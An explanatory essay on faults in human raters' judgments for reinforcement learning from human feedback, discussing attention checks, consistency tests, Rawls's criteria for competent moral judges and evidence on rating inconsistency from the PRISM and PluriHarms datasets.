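# Faults in rater judgments that can be found without moral standards: inattention, haste, chatbot use, and a taste for long or confident answers

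## Rater judgments and the faults that can be found without judging their content

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments of the systems' outputs. Companies use it mostly on language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, and mostly for qualities that nobody knows how to write as a formula, such as whether an answer is helpful or could hurt someone. Raters are the people paid or recruited to read AI outputs and decide which are better.

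Some rater judgments are faulty because the rater clicked without reading, rushed, handed the question to a chatbot, or preferred an answer for its length and confident tone. It seems that a company could find these faults and discard the affected judgments without first settling what is right and wrong. Whether it can is partly a question of data quality and partly an old problem in moral philosophy about how far anyone can go in deciding whose judgments to trust before deciding which judgments are good.

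### From a label to a trained system

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the method, describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect judgments from raters and train a second model to predict those judgments. Finally, they adjust the first model until the second model gives its answers high scores.

A preference label records which of two answers to a prompt a rater judged better. Some interfaces also let the rater mark how much better, on a scale of five or eight points, but developers commonly reduce this to "A over B" before training. The label is relative, so if both answers are bad, it records only which one the rater thought was less bad.

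Next comes the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the score. To connect scores with labels, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two scores and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The probability that a rater chooses A depends only on the difference between the scores. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the probability is 0.73, so about 73 raters in 100 should choose A. Equal scores give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95.

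Training uses the formula in reverse, to infer scores from labels. The developers adjust the reward model to make the labels they collected as probable as possible, in practice by minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$. When A is ahead by 1, a label in favour of A adds 0.31 to the sum being averaged, and a label in favour of B adds 1.31, which pushes the two scores back towards each other. The sum doesn't depend on how a label came about, so a stray click counts as much as a choice made after four minutes of thought.

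In the last step, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the model close to where it started. Small mistakes can grow at this step. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that when the optimisation is strong, even a slight gap between two scores can shift a lot of probability from one answer to the other.

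Human raters are no longer the only source of labels. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while one from an AI model costs less than a cent. In mathematics and other subjects where software can check the answer, developers can train on the result of that check. Lambert nonetheless expects human labels to stay in use, and companies still treat them as a major technical advantage. They matter most where no answer key exists, such as on moral questions.

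### Why a company cannot simply hire people with good values

The choice of raters affects what the system learns. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), pooling comparisons from many people does not produce a neutral "human preference". The scores depend on whom the developers sampled and how they combined the answers. This raises the question of why developers shouldn't just pick raters whose values are right.

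If raters are to be the source of an AI system's values, choosing them by whether their values are right assumes what was to be learned. Suppose a company asks applicants whether it is ever acceptable to lie to a dying parent, and hires only those who answer no. The reward model will learn that such lies are wrong, which the company already believed and could have written down as a rule without paying raters. The philosopher John Rawls recognized this circularity in 1951 and designed his account of competent moral judges to avoid it.

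*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that utility theory, which underlies such scores, constrains how preferences fit together but not which preferences are acceptable. The Bradley-Terry model has the same limitation, so developers can fit it to labels from cruel raters as easily as to labels from kind ones.

Checking raters is not always circular, though. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also observe that raters in RLHF mostly judge how well an answer meets a criterion somebody else has set, such as helpfulness, harmlessness or truthfulness, rather than report what they themselves would like. A company that has spelled out its criterion in detail can check a rater against it, as an employer checks a building inspector against the code, because it has already chosen its values and wants the rater only to apply them. But a word like "harmless" settles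 few hard cases, and raters have to use their own values where the written guidance runs out. Even where the guidance is full, Lambert lists it as an open question whether professional raters follow their instructions or their own values.

### Checks that leave moral questions open

A norm-neutral check is a test of a judgment that doesn't require deciding which moral judgments are correct. It typically looks for a process fault, which is a flaw in how the rater produced the judgment rather than in what it says. Screening means removing or down-weighting raters or labels that fail such a check.

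"Neutral" promises a little too much, because every check measures a judgment against some standard. What matters is which kind.

Moral standards concern what is right, fair or cruel. A company that discards a label because the rater preferred an answer recommending revenge is applying a moral standard, so its check is not norm-neutral.

Standards of evidence and reasoning concern whether a person is in a position to judge at all. Someone who has not read an answer cannot have weighed it, and someone who believes a poisonous medicine is harmless will misjudge advice about taking it. People who disagree bitterly about ethics can agree on both points.

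The task instructions cover what the rater agreed to do, such as reading both answers in full or working without outside tools. A rater who breaks one of these instructions has not done the job as agreed, whatever anyone thinks of the verdict, but the verdict may still be good. An instruction that looks procedural can also contain a moral standard. A rater who doesn't follow the instruction "Prefer the answer that respects the user's freedom to decide" may simply disagree with it.

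People also approve and disapprove by standards that are not moral. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026), for instance, has an annotation rule that separates moral standards from four non-moral kinds, including etiquette. A check can therefore avoid moral standards and still depend on somebody's taste or manners.

### One evening's ratings

An invented example helps distinguish the four faults. Mara rates answers at home for a fixed sum per comparison and has forty pairs of answers to compare tonight. Her instructions are to read both answers in full, choose the more helpful one unless it encourages harm, and use no other software.

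*Inattention.* By the tenth pair, the rater has the television on and is clicking the left-hand answer every time. She would have chosen the other answer if the two had swapped places on the screen, so her label doesn't depend on the content of either.

At the seventeenth pair, the rater is looking at the screen again. The two answers total six hundred words, and she chooses after nine seconds, too soon to have read them through. Haste differs from inattention because she may still have based her choice on something in the opening lines.

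*Use of a chatbot.* Mara has to give a written reason for her choice on the twenty-third pair. She pastes everything into a chatbot and submits its choice and explanation as her own. The explanation is good and addresses both answers in detail. A reviewer who looked only at the text would think she was the most careful rater of the evening.

*Preference for long or confident answers.* In the thirty-first pair, a user asks whether to report a friend who claims pay for hours she spent looking after her sick mother. One answer explains in eighty words that much depends on what the friend has already told her manager. The other is three hundred words long, has headings, and states flatly that the user must report her. Mara reads both in full and picks the longer one. She may have picked it because it gave the user more to act on, or because its length and confidence made it seem knowledgeable.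 Nobody can tell which from the label, and Mara may not know herself.

The company has planted two types of attention check among the forty pairs. An instructed item tells the rater which option to select, with a sentence such as "If you are reading this, choose the answer on the right" placed halfway through one of the answers. An answer-key item looks like an ordinary comparison, but its designers consider one answer obviously right. For example, a user asks for the boiling point of water, and one answer gives it while the other is about cats.

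Mara can fail either item by not reading, but the two items use different standards. The instructed item tests only whether she followed an instruction. The answer-key item also depends on whether its designers chose the right answer, which is easy in the boiling water example. But suppose the user wants to track a former girlfriend's phone, and the designers think refusing is obviously right. Almost everyone will agree with them, but the check now includes a moral judgment, and a rater can fail it by disagreeing.

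*Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025) used a setting close to real practice. The researchers gave paid annotators on Prolific, a recruitment platform, thirty dilemmas per task. They asked the annotators to read carefully, warned them that the task contained several screening questions, and told them not to search for answers online.

### Errors that averaging removes and errors that it does not

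One careless label among thousands does little harm. How much many of them do depends on whether they lean the same way.

Random errors can favor either answer. Suppose careful raters would prefer answer A to answer B 88% of the time, which corresponds to a score difference of 2. If one rater in five clicks at random instead, A's share falls to about 80% and the difference to about 1.4. The reward model will underestimate how much better A is, but A will still score higher, and with more labels the developers can be more certain that it is ahead.

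Systematic error pushes judgments in one direction. When it comes from one person's habit, such as Mara's habit of clicking left, it can be easy to fix. If the software shuffles which answer appears on which side, her habit favours no particular answer and her errors become random.

Shared error is a mistake that many raters make in the same direction. Suppose careful raters would prefer A 65% of the time, but three raters in ten always choose the longer answer, which is B. A's share drops to 45.5%, so B wins by a score difference of only 0.18. A million more labels from the same pool would confirm this result. The final stage of training then enlarges B's advantage. In the usual mathematical account, the ideal outcome of that stage multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is the score and $\beta$ is the strength of the optimisation. If the two answers start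 out equally likely and $\beta$ is 10, the trained system will give B about 86% of the time, although careful raters would usually prefer A.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) write in *Position* that disagreement between raters is mainly random error when raters understand the question in the same way, hold stable views on it, and have an interface that records those views accurately. Many comparisons in which one answer is plainly better probably meet these conditions. Questions about values meet them less often.

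Lambert offers a more optimistic rule of thumb, that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while labels from AI models have less noise and more bias. If so, more data can correct most human error. But Lambert also warns that preference data is biased towards long answers, familiar formatting and flattery, so the bias in human labels is small only compared with that in AI labels. The rule also assumes that human raters make their own judgments. If a thousand raters consult the same chatbot, their labels will share its bias.

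Attention checks cannot detect some of the errors that raters share. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of a group of raters, most of whom are insensitive to certain antisemitic tropes or sexually demeaning images. Such raters may read every word, take their time and work unaided. They may lack some knowledge, such as what a trope has historically meant, and a test of evidence could reveal that. But they also fail to see that something is wrong, and calling that a failure requires a moral standard.

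### Four views of what the checks can establish

Rawls holds that we can identify good moral judges by their knowledge, their reasonableness and the conditions in which they decide, without looking at their verdicts. Ghafouri and colleagues hold that someone must show that ratings express preferences at all before anyone asks how to combine them. Some philosophers doubt that outsiders can recognise a moral expert. They answer that careful procedure does not show a judge to be reliable, because outsiders lack the moral knowledge needed to test whether careful judges reach correct verdicts. *Label from Somewhere* (2026) observes that raters' value judgments depend on their experience and social position. On the last view, it follows that screening out raters removes values along with errors.

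## The view that good judges can be picked by how they judge

People who disagree about what is fair can often agree on who should decide. Two neighbours arguing over a fence may both accept an arbitrator who knows the facts, listens to each of them and has nothing to gain, though neither can predict her decision. Rawls's *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951) bases a method for ethics on this kind of agreement.

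Rawls wants a reasonable way to decide which of several competing interests should prevail. His method begins by choosing competent judges and collecting the judgments they make in good conditions. He then looks for a set of principles that would lead anyone who applied them deliberately to the same judgments as the judges made in every case. He calls such a set an explication, and he expects it to come close to the reasonable principles of ethics, if there are any.

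A reward model loosely resembles an explication, since developers also fit it to judgments on particular cases and then apply it to new ones. But Rawls wanted principles that an ordinary person could read and use, and he would have fitted them only to selected judgments from selected people.

### Four marks of a competent judge

The judge needs only normal intelligence, because Rawls assumes that ordinary people, like brilliant ones, have moral insight. She also needs to know what an average intelligent person knows about the world and the usual consequences of common actions, as well as the facts of the case in front of her.

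A reasonable judge bases her beliefs on evidence, looks for reasons on both sides of a moral question, and is willing to reconsider an opinion when someone gives her a new argument. She also knows her own leanings and tries to correct for them. A person fails this last requirement if he has never noticed his prejudices, or if he gives in to them because he thinks everybody is biased.

Finally, she needs what Rawls calls sympathetic knowledge of the conflicting interests. She has some of it from her own life. Where she lacks the experience, she must imagine what an interest means to the people who have it, without judging its worth by her own preferences. She must then consider every interest in the case as carefully as if it were her own.

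The question in Mara's thirty-first pair was about a friend who claimed pay for hours she spent nursing her mother. A competent judge would know roughly what happens to employees who file false hours, and could imagine both losing wages because a parent is ill and being the colleague who covered the shifts.

Rawls admits that these marks are vague and that many people will be borderline. He thinks they still describe a type everyone recognises, the sort of person we call reasonable or impartial and would want to decide a case in which we had a stake.

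### Why Rawls ignores the judges' verdicts

None of the four marks depends on what the judge concludes. Rawls insists that nobody may define competent judges by what they say in particular cases or by the principles they use, because he wants to use their decisions as reasons to accept principles. Suppose someone proposes the principle that promises bind even when keeping them is inconvenient. Rawls would like to support it by pointing out that competent judges, deciding case by case without the principle in mind, reach the decisions it would give.

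Judges' decisions are a reason to accept a moral principle only if the judges could have decided otherwise. If judges were picked because they believe promises are binding, their judgments would be no better as evidence than those of raters hired for their views on lying to a dying parent. An opponent could support the opposite principle just as well by choosing a different panel.

Ignoring judges' verdicts isn't enough to pick good judges, since choosing them by height would ignore their verdicts too. Rawls therefore also defends his marks of a competent judge on the ground that experience links them with coming to know things. Intelligence, knowledge and the habits that make a person reasonable help in every kind of inquiry. He contrasts this with ideologies that reserve the knowledge of justice for some race, class or institution, and so define competence by traits that have no known connection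 with finding anything out.

This is the best argument for the view. It gives people who disagree about ethics a reason to accept the same judges, because they already look for these marks in a doctor or a historian. Anyone who rejects the marks for moral questions has to claim that ignorance and bias do not damage moral judgment. Rawls also asks how much confidence we would have in principles that happened to match the judgments of people under severe duress. A company that discards labels from raters who hadn't read the answers relies on the same idea.

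Leaving out the selection of judges changes the method a good deal. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, trained a system called Delphi to predict people's verdicts on everyday situations, and they traced its theoretical framework to Rawls's 1951 paper. They describe his procedure as crowdsourcing the moral opinions of a wide variety of people, but Rawls says that restricting the class of judgments is part of what separates his inquiry from a psychological or sociological study. Delphi learned from 1.7 million crowdsourced judgments and predicted unseen ones correctly 92.8% of the time, against 60.2% for GPT-3, a leading language model of the period. Those figures measure how well Delphi reproduced its raters' judgments, so they can't be used to determine whether the raters were good judges.

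### Seven conditions on a judgment

Competent people still judge badly when they are afraid or poorly informed, so Rawls also restricts which of their judgments count. He calls those that qualify "considered judgments". Most of his conditions correspond roughly to checks a company can run on its raters.

| What Rawls requires | His reason | Nearest check on paid raters |
|---|---|---|
| The judge is safe from the foreseeable consequences of her verdict | Fear obstructs justice | Pay that doesn't depend on the verdict |
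| She has nothing to gain personally | Partiality obstructs justice | Rules against conflicts of interest |
| The case is a real conflict of interests, preferably a familiar one and not especially hard | People have had a chance to reflect on such problems | Questions from real users |
| Careful inquiry into the facts comes first, and everyone concerned has a fair chance to state their side | Without the facts, only luck produces a just decision | Minimum reading times, comprehension questions |
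| The judge feels certain | Judgments that seem confused even to their makers are less worth studying | Confidence ratings |
| Competent judges agree on similar cases at other times and places | Disagreement among competent people undermines confidence in the answer | Repeated items, agreement between raters |
| The judge does not consciously and systematically apply ethical principles | The judgment could not then test those principles | None; written guidelines work against it |

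Reading time tests only a small part of what Rawls means by inquiry. A rater can spend four minutes on the page without looking into anything. Even if Mara reads both answers carefully, she has only the user's account of the friend, since neither the friend nor her employer has had a chance to reply.

Pay is harder to classify. *MM-SCALE* (2026) describes a fairly typical moral rating task on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. The researchers set pay at the equivalent of $12 an hour, based on the median time people took in pilot studies. Raters earned the same whether they called an action acceptable or unacceptable, but they had a stake in finishing quickly. With a fixed sum per task, a rater who takes half the median time earns $24 an hour, and one who takes twice as long earns $6. Rawls was worried about judges with an interest in the verdict, and had no need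 to consider judges who gain by reaching it without thinking.

The same task was open only to workers who had completed over 1,000 jobs and whose earlier clients had approved more than 95% of their work. This rule probably keeps out many careless people. But a client who dislikes a worker's answers can reject them, and enough rejections will shut the worker out of later tasks. If workers suspect that clients reject unusual opinions, they have a reason to give the expected ones. The rule can then violate Rawls's requirement that the judge be safe from the consequences of her verdict.

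The mismatch is clearest with hypothetical cases, which Rawls excludes entirely. *MM-SCALE* uses only such cases. Its raters saw a computer-generated image of a social setting and scored how acceptable it would be for someone to take each of three to five actions there. Real users' questions come closer to what Rawls wanted, but the rater is still judging two pieces of advice about a conflict instead of settling it. Rawls also preferred easy, familiar cases, while companies ask raters many moral questions that are hard and unfamiliar.

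Invented cases let a company ask every rater the same question and vary one detail at a time. That is an advantage, but it doesn't address Rawls's reason for the restriction, which is that people judge better on problems they have had occasion to think about.

Rawls's ban on applying principles also conflicts with ordinary rating practice, because a good rater follows the written guidelines. If the guidelines favour answers that respect the user's freedom to decide, and 90% of the labels do too, the company learns only that its raters can follow an instruction. The labels aren't evidence about whether the instruction is good, just as agreement from a hand-picked panel isn't evidence for the principle its members were picked to agree with. Labels are evidence about values only to the extent that raters went beyond the guidelines.

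In form, though, a preference label closely resembles a considered judgment. Rawls says that a considered judgment gives no reasons and states only which interest the judge feels should prevail. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) treats this lack of reasons as a gap to fill. Its annotators first decide whether an action is wrong and then, if they think it is, choose one or more grounds from a list of ten, including harm, justice and gratitude. People can give the same verdict on different grounds, so the paper compares agreement on verdicts with agreement on grounds. Asking for grounds has a drawback by Rawls's standards, however, because raters who know that a list of principles is coming may start using it to reach their verdicts.

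### What agreement between judges adds

Stability is the only condition that nobody can check by watching a single judge. Repeating an item shows whether a judge agrees with herself, but Rawls also requires that competent judges generally reach the same verdict. If a third of them decide one way, a third decide the other way and the rest don't know, none of their judgments on that question is a considered judgment.

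The stability condition requires comparing what the judges say. The comparison uses no moral standard, because it would accept agreement on anything. Alican (2017), in *Rawls's Justification Model for Ethics*, points out that by definition, considered judgments therefore cannot conflict much. He coins the term "sensible moral judgments" for those that meet every condition except stability, and doubts that competent judges across history would agree on many of them. If they wouldn't, the procedure may justify only what nearly everyone already accepts.

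O'Neil, in *On Rawls' Justification Procedure*, regards the reliance on consensus as a strength. Critics had accused Rawls of building ethics on intuitions, and O'Neil replies that Rawls uses only judgments on which competent judges agree, which is no less objective than scientific practice. This answers the complaint that the intuitions are private hunches, but it doesn't help with questions on which careful people remain divided, which make up much of what companies ask their raters. A company that applied the stability condition strictly would have to discard its labels on those questions, whichever side they favoured.

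Expertise and good conditions also don't guarantee stable judgments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Reflective Equilibrium* cites an experiment in which professional philosophers' judgments changed with the order and wording of the cases. Neither reflection nor expertise on the topic reduced the effect.

### Equal care and felt certainty

Most of Rawls's marks of a good judge would help a person inquire into anything. Equal care for everyone's interests is an exception, since a chemist can do excellent work without it. Rawls changes his wording here, writing that the intellectual virtues "are found" to help inquiry of every type but that the habits of sympathy "are believed" to be necessary for fair decisions. We can find out that knowledge helps chemists because experiments test their conclusions. Nobody has a similar set of decisions confirmed to be fair, so we can't show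 in the same way that equal care produces them.

Rawls could answer that equal care governs how a judge considers a case and leaves her free to reach any conclusion. She may imagine a stranger's loss as vividly as her own child's and still decide that parents should put their children first. This answer works for many disagreements, but it works less well when people disagree about whose interests deserve care. Someone who believes that a murderer has forfeited all claim to sympathy will not consider the murderer's interests as if they were his own, so he will fail to qualify as a judge because of a moral belief.

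Alican's main example makes the difficulty sharper. Many citizens of Athens in the age of Pericles thought that justice required distinctions of class. Rawls's rule against choosing judges by their verdicts means that we can't call these citizens incompetent because we find their view repellent. Some of them surely failed the test of equal care, because they never thought about what low rank meant to the people who had it. But an Athenian might have thought about it carefully and still found the ranking just. Either he passes, and competent judges disagree about something very important, or we insist that nobody who really gave equal care could have reached his conclusion, which turns equal care into a test of verdicts.

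Selecting judgments by how certain the rater feels lets in dogmatic raters. Rawls calls this feeling certitude and distinguishes it from certainty, which is a relation between a claim and the evidence for it. Fanatics have plenty of certitude. Rawls's full scheme should exclude them for lacking an open mind, but a confidence rating doesn't test for this. A company that kept only the labels its raters felt most confident about would keep the fanatics' labels and might lose those of a rater who hesitated because she understood both sides.

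*Label from Somewhere* gives some reason to expect this. When its researchers gave annotators a way to reflect on their value judgments, the annotators drew on their own experience and imagined other people's perspectives, habits that Rawls calls sympathetic knowledge. They also often expressed uncertainty, so Rawls's demand for certainty may exclude judgments from the people who best meet his other demands.

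### What Rawls and his defenders later changed

In the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, Rawls (1999) restates the conditions much more briefly. He now defines considered judgments as those in which our moral capacities are most likely to appear undistorted. We can set aside judgments that we make hesitantly, when upset or frightened, or when we stand to gain. The remaining judgments should come from someone with the ability, opportunity and desire to decide correctly. Rawls adds that the same sort of criteria identify considered judgments on any subject.

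This list leaves out equal care, real cases and agreement between judges, which makes it easier to defend as neutral. But its purpose has also changed. Rawls says that for this book only the views of the reader and the author count, and that we use other people's opinions to clear our own heads. He is describing how a person might examine her own convictions, so the later version helps a company much less in choosing among strangers.

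It also gives considered judgments less authority. A person compares her considered judgments with general principles and adjusts either until they fit, a state Rawls calls reflective equilibrium. In the wide form, which he prefers, she also weighs rival theories and the arguments for them. The 1951 paper had already allowed for some revision. It gives the example that people often blame someone for a trait he could not have avoided, then withdraw the blame when they see that it conflicts with a principle they accept.

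Knight (2006), in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, defends the method but drops the requirement that judgments be confident. He imagines two principles, P and Q, that give different answers in ten cases. He accepts all ten of P's answers with little confidence and one of Q's with complete confidence. If only confident judgments count, Q wins because of one case, although P does better in the other nine. Knight would include every judgment at first and reject the weak ones later if necessary. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a political example, in which a man with far-right commitments feels a weak, uncertain attraction to equality and liberty. Requiring confidence would exclude the judgments that might have changed his mind.

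Knight keeps the other conditions and adds some. He excludes judgments that rest on faulty logic or a false belief about the facts, and mentions tiredness and drink as sources of distortion. He argues that people readily reject a judgment once they know that it came from bad information or self-interest, so the public already accepts this standard. He concedes that it is "rather undemanding" and often leaves many mutually contradictory judgments in place. For example, the conditions remove prejudices that depend on factual or logical errors, but by Knight's account many prejudices do not depend on such errors.

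For the rest, Knight recommends much more reflection. He says a person should study other people's views, ask how her upbringing shaped her own, and seek out experiences that might correct her biases. A white middle-class man, for example, could watch a film about the lives of black working-class women. Knight thinks some prejudices will survive even then.

In *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, Brophy (2025) describes a "filtration" that turns moral reactions into considered judgments by removing the effects of haste, duress, self-interest and error. He sees a similar process in how developers vet the data they use to train language models. He stresses that the filtered judgments are provisional, and complains that current methods often revise judgments to fit principles but seldom do the reverse.

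The filter cannot replace the later stages. The philosophers Kelly and McGrath object to the method on the grounds that a person might have the ability, opportunity and desire to judge well and still hold that killing at random is morally required. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, excluding such judgments from the start would take moral criteria as well as standards of evidence. Defenders of the method would rather admit them and see whether the person still holds them after considering every relevant argument. A rater who submits a label and moves on to the next pair does not go through that later stage.

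## The view that a rating must first be shown to express a preference

Rawls's conditions protect a judgment from fear, self-interest and ignorance, so they assume that the judge has formed one. But paid raters have to enter a score whether or not they have formed a judgment.

Ghafouri and colleagues want companies to check that ratings express preferences before combining them. Their main test is whether a rater gives the same answer when asked the same question again. Suppose Mara scores an answer 80 out of 100 on Monday and 20 on Thursday. If her view stayed the same, she misreported it at least once, and if she had no view, neither score expresses a preference. People with opposing moral opinions can accept this test because it doesn't require knowing how good the answer was.

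The company can't tell from the test which score to keep. Mara may also have changed her mind on Wednesday, so a single mismatch proves little. And the test works only if the two questions are the same, and deciding whether they are takes more judgment than one might expect.

### Random answers and lazy ones

The idea comes from research on public opinion. Converse (1964), in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, used interviews in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many switched sides between interviews. Converse tested an extreme explanation, that some people had views that never changed and everyone else answered at random. If so, anyone who switched between 1956 and 1958 was answering at random, and their 1958 answers should not predict their 1960 ones. On a question about electric power and housing, the correlations almost exactly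 matched his prediction. The fit was looser on other questions, so a small group might really have changed their minds. Converse later called the random answers non-attitudes.

His model implies that repeating a question once is not enough to identify people who have no view. If sixty people in a hundred pick at random between two answers, about thirty of them will give the same answer twice by chance and look the same as the forty who have a view. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least fifteen to twenty repeated items per rater. A rater who picks at random has less than a 2% chance of giving the same answer both times on twelve or more of fifteen repeated items.

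*Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion* examined the same interviews and rejected the claim that only 20 to 30% of Americans had real attitudes. It argued that a real attitude can produce somewhat different answers at different times. The political scientist John Zaller later explained how this might happen. People have several considerations that bear on an issue, and they answer from whichever come to mind. Someone who worries about both crime and police violence may answer a question about police budgets differently on two days, even though they care about the subject both times.

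Other people have a view but don't take the trouble to consult it. The psychologist Jon Krosnick called this satisficing in *Response strategies for coping with the cognitive demands of attitude measures* (1991). When a good answer would take a lot of effort, some respondents think only briefly or not at all, and give an answer that seems acceptable. They may choose the first reasonable option, agree with whatever statement they are given, or rate every item on a list much the same.

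Some of these habits produce very consistent answers. A rater who gives everything 70 this week will do so again next week and pass any test that repeats the questions. Mara's habit of clicking left shows up only if the company swaps the two answers on the screen. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore propose checking consistency across presentation orders as well as over time and between wordings. They also suggest comparing a rater's answers to different questions about the same value, such as privacy.

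### Preferences that the question creates

Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, argues that people often have no preference until somebody asks for one, and that they then build one from whatever the question brings to mind.

His best-known evidence comes from a Las Vegas casino, where he and Sarah Lichtenstein offered gamblers pairs of bets. In one pair, the safer bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and otherwise lost 24. The riskier bet gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and otherwise lost 5. Both are worth nine chips on average. The gamblers first chose a bet and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. About half chose the safer bet, and 87% of those then put a higher price on the riskier one.

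Slovic thinks that naming a price draws attention to the amount of money one could win. When he and his colleagues replaced cash prizes with prizes such as cinema passes and restaurant dinners, the share of reversals fell from 41% to 24%. Two economists who hoped to discredit the finding ran experiments that addressed thirteen possible flaws, but the reversals persisted. Others eventually eliminated them in markets that gave people repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, none of which a rater gets when judging a pair only once.

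Slovic warns against concluding that the choice shows what the gambler really wants and the price is a mistake, because the evidence shows only that the two disagree. The same problem arises outside casinos. In another experiment, 41% of people chose cleaner air over a computer upgrade and then put a higher cash value on the upgrade. A company that asks raters to choose between answers may therefore get a different ranking than if it asked the same people for scores.

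A constructed preference can still be useful. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that if a rater picks answer A in 75% of contexts, a developer can reasonably treat that as a weak preference. In the Bradley-Terry model, a 75% rate corresponds to a score difference of about 1.1. They worry that developers also train on ratings that express no preference, and on shifts caused by wording or screen position.

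### Measuring inconsistency in two datasets

Most preference datasets can't be used to check any of this, because raters seldom see the same item twice. Ghafouri and colleagues found two with enough overlap. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people talked to 21 language models and rated the replies on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a number from 1 to 100 without displaying it. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 (the weather in Seattle) to 100 (how to traffic children across borders).

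To find near-repeats, Ghafouri and colleagues used software that turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, they kept pairs that the same person had rated and that scored at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms. They called a pair inconsistent if its two ratings differed by 15 points or more, which is about one standard deviation of a rater's score shifts. By this measure, 136 of 683 PRISM pairs (19.9%) and 240 of 673 PluriHarms pairs (35.7%) were inconsistent.

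The PRISM figure is doubtful. In a robustness check at the same threshold, the researchers count 43,933 similar pairs instead of 683 and find 54.9% of them inconsistent. They don't explain the difference. The larger pool may include different models' replies to the same prompt. If so, many of the raters counted as inconsistent thought one reply was better than another.

### Forty-four identical repeats

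Inconsistency is clearest when the same person gives different scores to the same reply from the same model to the same prompt. Only 44 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs are of this kind. The scores differ by 35 points on average. One rater scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the prompt "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 cases into four categories by what they thought had caused them. In a non-attitude, the content gives the rater no plausible basis for a preference. In a constructed preference, the content supports more than one reasonable verdict. A measurement artefact is a score that suggests confusion or carelessness, such as 91 for a reply that only repeated the user's words. The last category covers real views that haven't settled.

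| Content of the exchange | Cases | Non-attitude | Constructed preference | Measurement artefact | Real but unsettled view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greetings, thanks and the like | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Factual questions | 8 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Matters of opinion or taste | 10 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Ethics and politics | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Requests for a piece of work | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

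The researchers did not classify ratings by scores alone. One rater gave the reply to a thank-you message scores of 100 and 50, and the researchers called this a non-attitude. Another user asked for a story about chicken and dumplings and got advice on planning a cookbook. That reply also received 100 and 50, but the researchers called this a constructed preference, because one could see the advice as helpful or as ignoring the request. They may well be right about both, but they had to judge which replies give a person something to care about, so the classification isn't neutral in the way that the mismatch between scores is. They admit that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently.

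The paper argues mainly about value judgments and predicts that non-attitudes and related problems are common in them. But only four of the 44 cases involve ethics or politics, and all 25 non-attitudes concern small talk or facts instead. The cases also can't show how often raters are inconsistent, because the researchers examined only repeat ratings that differed by at least 15 points.

Some of the repeats may have appeared at the same time. After the opening turn of a PRISM conversation, Kirk and colleagues showed participants two replies from the same model. A model can produce the same words twice, so a rater may have seen two identical replies side by side and guessed that the task was to rank them. The greeting with three scores must have appeared in at least two turns, but several of the other published examples look like replies from the middle of a conversation, where this could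 have happened. Four of the nine PRISM examples in the paper also include a score of exactly 50. If the slider starts in the middle, the rater may never have moved it in those cases.

### Which of two requests is worse

Each PluriHarms rater saw each prompt once, so the evidence there comes from seven pairs of similar prompts. The researchers judged the two requests equivalent in three pairs, and one prompt more harmful than the other in the remaining four.

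In 16.7% of the score pairs for equivalent prompts, the rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points. In the most striking case, one prompt asked for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and rapidly increase reactivity while ignoring alarms, and the other asked for a plan to maximise power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. One rater gave the first 100 and the second 0. In 7.9% of the score pairs for unequal prompts, the supposedly milder prompt scored more than 15 points higher than the other. Together, these inconsistent pairs make up 78 of the 673 score pairs, or 11.6%.

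That is much lower than the 35.7% in the paper's headline count, which includes every gap of 15 points or more. In about 106 of those 240 cases the rater had scored the more harmful prompt higher, as the researchers thought she should. So they counted her as inconsistent in one analysis and as consistent in the other. (The main text describes the categories differently, but only the appendix's definitions fit the totals.)

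A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent and which were worse. In one pair, both prompts ask what household items people use to injure themselves, but one adds that the user wants to avoid the risks. The researcher expected raters to find that version less harmful. A rater who knows that people disguise dangerous requests this way could reasonably find it more suspicious, and this pair had the most violations, at 11.2%. In another pair, one prompt asks what degrees senior executives at Goldman Sachs hold and the other asks where its chief executive studied. These are different questions that count as equivalent because neither seems harmful, which is a judgment about harm.

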